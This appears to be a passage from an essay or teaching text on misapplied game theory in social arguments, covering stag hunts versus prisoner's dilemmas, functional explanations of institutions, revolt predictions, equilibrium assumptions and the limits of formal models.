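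Even Jervis seems to mistake a stag hunt for a prisoner's dilemma. He discusses a plan to guarantee white Rhodesians a fair price for their property if they left the country, and he thought the guarantee would make them more likely to stay. He calls their situation a prisoner's dilemma with many players, but he also assumes that all of them are willing to stay if most of the others do, which makes it a stag hunt by his own definitions. The distinction explains why the guarantee could work even if nobody used it, since people would have less to fear from being the last to leave.

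In *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Abram Demski argues more generally that an apparent prisoner's dilemma may be closer to a stag hunt if the players meet repeatedly, have reputations to protect, can sign enforceable contracts, or know a good deal about how the others think.

Repetition shows how the change happens. Take the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, repeated every year with a discount factor of 0.9, and consider two strategies. One is to cooperate until the other player defects and then defect forever, and the other is always to defect. The total payoffs, with A's first, are:

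| | B cooperates until betrayed | B always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates until betrayed** | 30, 30 | 9, 14 |
| **A always defects** | 14, 9 | 10, 10 |

This has the structure of a stag hunt. Cooperation is worth the risk if the chance that the other player will try it is more than 1/17 (about 6 percent), so it no longer follows that everyone will defect.

Demski also argues that most stag hunts in real life involve several stags, and that people disagree about which one to hunt. He compares this to two friends choosing a pub. One pub gives Alice a payoff of 20 and Bob 10, the other gives Alice 10 and Bob 20, and going to different pubs gives neither more than 2. On this view, most collective action problems are bargaining problems, since people can usually enforce a solution once they have agreed on one. That last premise is doubtful, because the declining power and the ruler in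 earlier sections could each identify an agreement that everyone would prefer, but nobody could enforce it.

A reader of the post tested the claim on five supposed prisoner's dilemmas listed on Wikipedia and decided that four fitted the pub game better: climate negotiations, personal relationships, the nuclear arms race, and doping in sport. Doping counted only because athletes and officials can negotiate over an authority to punish it. Advertising by rival firms remained a prisoner's dilemma because the law restricts what the firms may agree on. One reader's judgment of five examples can't establish what is true of most dilemmas, but the advertising case is a reason to ask whether the players can talk to one another before assuming that they can find a way out.

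Amadae (2015), in *Prisoners of Reason*, gives less weight to repetition. The standard result requires the same two players to keep meeting with no known end, so Amadae thinks it has little relevance to a large economy. The 1,000 farmers in the section on collective action would face the same difficulty.

Amadae also describes how the prisoner's dilemma became a general model of social life. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that studied game theory for its possible use in nuclear strategy. By the end of the 1960s theorists were using it to analyze arms control, and in the 1970s they extended it to bargaining in markets. They have since applied it to the social contract, voting, pollution, vaccination and standing up at sporting events. This wide use makes it easy to call a situation a prisoner's dilemma without checking whether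 the people in it have the preferences the game assumes, though it doesn't show that any particular application is wrong.

To show how much people assume when they call a situation a Prisoner's Dilemma, Amadae imagines several ways a prisoner might reason. Each prisoner gets one year if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other gets ten years.

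- A commando stays silent out of honor, whatever the price.
- A team member asks what is best for both prisoners together, and stays silent.
- A believer in universal reason expects the other to reason the same way, and so to make the same choice. Both staying silent is better than both confessing, so this prisoner stays silent.
- A prisoner who wants assurance would stay silent if sure that the other would, but confesses out of fear.
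- A strategist wants only a shorter sentence, and confesses whatever the other does.

Most game theorists accept only the last answer. They can reply that the commando and the team member care about something besides prison, so their payoffs are different and they are not in a prisoner's dilemma. The prisoner who wants assurance is in a stag hunt. This reply defends the theory but weakens the informal argument, because all five prisoners face the same prison sentences, so the sentences alone can't establish which game they are playing.

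The prisoner who believes in universal reason reaches a conclusion that depends on treating the two choices as linked, but standard game theory assumes that each prisoner chooses independently.

### "This institution exists because it serves the powerful"

Some arguments explain an institution by its effects. Elster, in *Ulysses and the Sirens*, found such arguments throughout Marxist writing on education, bureaucracy and many other subjects. He complained that Marxists could protect these arguments from any evidence by changing the period they considered. If a law hurts business owners this year, a defender of the argument can claim that the law will help them in the long run.

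A defender can also change who is said to benefit. *Sociology 915 Interrogations #9*, the notes for a 2004 seminar at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, summarizes Elster's point that a state action might serve an individual capitalist, the capitalist class, or the capitalist system. Almost any policy helps at least one of these at some time.

In *Marxism, functionalism, and game theory* (1982), Elster argued that without knowledge of the mechanism by which individuals bring about the effects described, the large Marxist claims about society were "condemned to remain at the level of speculation". He recommended game theory because it deals with struggles, alliances and other interactions between people with different aims.

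Elster gave an example in a later essay in Roemer's collection *Analytical Marxism* (1986). When wages rise, firms tend to adopt labor-saving inventions. Some Marxists explained this by the interest of capital as a whole, since such inventions reduce the demand for workers and so hold wages down. Elster objected that capital is not a person who can see its interests and act on them.

Suppose a machine costs its owner more than it saves, but slightly lowers every firm's wage bill by reducing the demand for labor. If the players are individual firms, each is in the same position as the farmer deciding whether to lobby, so their common interest cannot by itself explain why any of them buys the machine. Elster didn't think game theory could explain the pattern either, and wanted a causal account of how firms come to choose their inventions.

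The philosopher G. A. Cohen, who defended Marx's theory of history, replied that one can be justified in explaining something by its effects before knowing the mechanism. In a chapter of his 1978 book, reprinted in Roemer's collection, he considered industries in which small workshops give way to large factories. Suppose that factories grow wherever growth would cut costs, and not elsewhere. We would then have good reason to think they grow *because* growth cuts costs, even though we might not yet know whether managers planned the growth or competition eliminated the smaller firms.

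Cohen did not think that a practice's useful effect was enough to explain it. He imagined ten communities close to collapse because they have no religion. A prophet visits all ten, but only one accepts his teaching. That community survives and the others perish. The survivors needed a religion, but they adopted this one because they liked the prophet's looks.

To tell such an accident from a real explanation, a researcher has to compare cases, including places where the institution would not have had the useful effect. Elster came to accept that this approach was hard to fault in principle, but he objected on practical grounds. He argued that there are often too few cases to compare, since capitalism, for instance, arose only once, and that researchers would learn more by looking for a mechanism than by collecting further examples.

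A third factor can also produce the pattern. Elster borrowed an example from the historian Paul Veyne, who thought people in the ancient world accepted their subjection because they unconsciously adjusted their beliefs to a situation they could not change. Severe inequality both caused this resignation and made it useful to the rulers. Resignation could therefore appear wherever it served the rulers, even though its usefulness to them did not cause it.

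Cohen seems right that good comparisons can support the explanation before anyone finds the mechanism. But a single institution in a single country offers no comparisons, which makes Elster's demand for a mechanism much harder to avoid. The mechanism also matters to reformers. If employers designed a labor court to favor themselves, they will probably defend it, but if it favors them by accident, they may not have organized to protect it. Schwartz, in *Functional Explanation and Metaphysical Individualism*, argues that Elster's own view of explanation supports functional explanation better than Cohen's does.

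### "The exploited will eventually revolt, so rulers will concede"

This prediction sounds like a single step from a grievance to a reform, but it needs at least eight premises:

| Premise | What may happen if it is false |
|---|---|
| The exploited reject their position | They resign themselves to it, as in Veyne's example |
| Enough of them would act together | Each stays home, although all would gain from a revolt |
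| A revolt has a good enough chance of success | A small concession, or none, keeps the peace |
| Rulers see the threat in time | They concede too little or too late |
| Conceding costs rulers less than repression | They repress |
| The exploited believe a concession will last | They revolt anyway |
| A concession makes people less willing to revolt | Rulers hold firm for fear of looking weak |
| Those who decide would suffer from a revolt | A ruler with money abroad takes the risk |

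If the eight premises were independent and each were 80 percent likely, all eight would hold only 17 percent of the time, so a chain of plausible steps can lead to an unlikely conclusion. This figure doesn't estimate how often reform happens, because the premises are not independent and rulers may concede for other reasons. Acemoglu and Robinson also need strong premises for their model of the franchise, but they state most of them openly, so critics know what to test.

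The prediction that a revolt will "eventually" come may be correct and still give a ruler no reason to concede. If a revolt has a 5 percent chance each year, the chance of one is 92 percent within 50 years but only 23 percent within five. Suppose a ruler plans to retire in five years, and would lose 100 in a revolt and 30 by conceding. His expected loss from refusing is about 23, so he refuses. No period of calm can refute the prediction either, because it doesn't give a date.

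Arguments about revolution sometimes assume that only one side thinks ahead. In his essay in Roemer's collection, Elster argues that Marx made this assumption about Germany in 1848, failing to treat his opponents as equally rational. Marx expected the middle class to overthrow the old feudal order with the workers' support. Yet he and Engels had just written in *The Communist Manifesto* that the workers would then turn against the middle class. Middle-class leaders could see the danger as well as Marx could, and they held back.

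### Beliefs hidden in the word "equilibrium"

Calling an outcome an equilibrium does not explain why anyone would reach it. Predicting a Nash equilibrium usually means assuming that the players have correct beliefs about one another. DiGiovanni, in *Taboo “equilibrium”*, a piece for the Center on Long-Term Risk, argues that this is a lot to assume about bargaining between advanced AI systems. Suppose two systems, Alice and Bob, use programs that commit them to their demands. Bob could avoid a clash by reading Alice's program before choosing his own, but Alice, foreseeing this, could have her program demand more from anyone who has looked. Bob may therefore prefer to commit himself without looking, and the two may end up with incompatible demands even though both reasoned well. DiGiovanni adds that it is unclear what even capable systems should infer from each other's past behavior, since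 their earlier dealings may have involved lower stakes or different conditions. Elster similarly criticized economists who assume that an equilibrium will occur without showing that it is the only solution or that any process leads to it.

### What a formal version can leave out

Formalizing an argument as a game does not guarantee a better explanation. In *The taming of institutions in economics* (2009), Spiegler and Milberg examined a school of economics that models institutions as background conditions for cost-benefit calculations. They found that the formal models were too sparse to explain much about complex institutions, and that the school's explanations relied on a vaguer and richer narrative version of the models, which they called "Quasi-Models".

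The budget game shows how this can happen. When a veto is worth 2 to the president, the assembly sends mild cuts. The model assumes the value of 2. A story about supporters who reward her for standing firm makes that value believable, but the proof gives no evidence for the story. Readers should therefore ask the seven questions about the story that accompanies a model, as well as about arguments that have no model.

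Simple assumptions can be useful even when everybody knows they are false. Farrell (2010), in *In Defense of Selfish Rationalism*, concedes that self-interest explains much behavior badly and that game theorists make far-fetched assumptions about what people know and can work out. He still defends assuming self-interest, as a hard test for political proposals. Many left-wing proposals rely on people being sociable and fair, and one that would work even among selfish people with conflicting interests is more likely to survive in practice. A proposal that fails the test might still work, because real people often cooperate when selfish ones would not.

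Farrell applies the same test to arguments for markets. Some economists have explained the institutions of capitalism as ways to reduce the costs of doing business. But selfish people with power would prefer rules that give them a larger share, even if those rules made the economy less efficient. Anyone who expects self-interest to produce efficient institutions also has to assume that nobody has the power to impose better terms for themselves, or that nobody would gain by using it.

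Selfishness is not always the hardest test, however. A reader commenting on Farrell's post points out that selfish people have no ethnic hatreds and don't hold grudges. Suppose a herder gains 10 by adding a cow that costs his neighbors 50 in total. A fine of 12 would deter him if he were selfish. But if he hated his neighbors enough to count every 10 they lost as a gain of 1 for himself, the cow would be worth 15 to him, and he would add it and pay the fine.

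The same reader objects that any institution worth studying contains thousands of connected problems of the kind economists model one at a time. People who have lived with an institution may understand how these problems fit together without being able to write down a game. DiGiovanni, who is wary of rules of thumb, accepts that they can capture considerations current models omit, but asks for a reason to trust them.

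Suppose a village elder predicts that a new grazing rule will fail, but a model in which herders are selfish and offenders are fined predicts that it will succeed. The seven questions may help her explain why she disagrees. Perhaps the only people who could report an offender depend on him for water, so nobody would enforce the fine. An analyst can add that dependence to the model. If she can't give a reason but has correctly predicted how several earlier rules would turn out, her record is still evidence that the model leaves something out.
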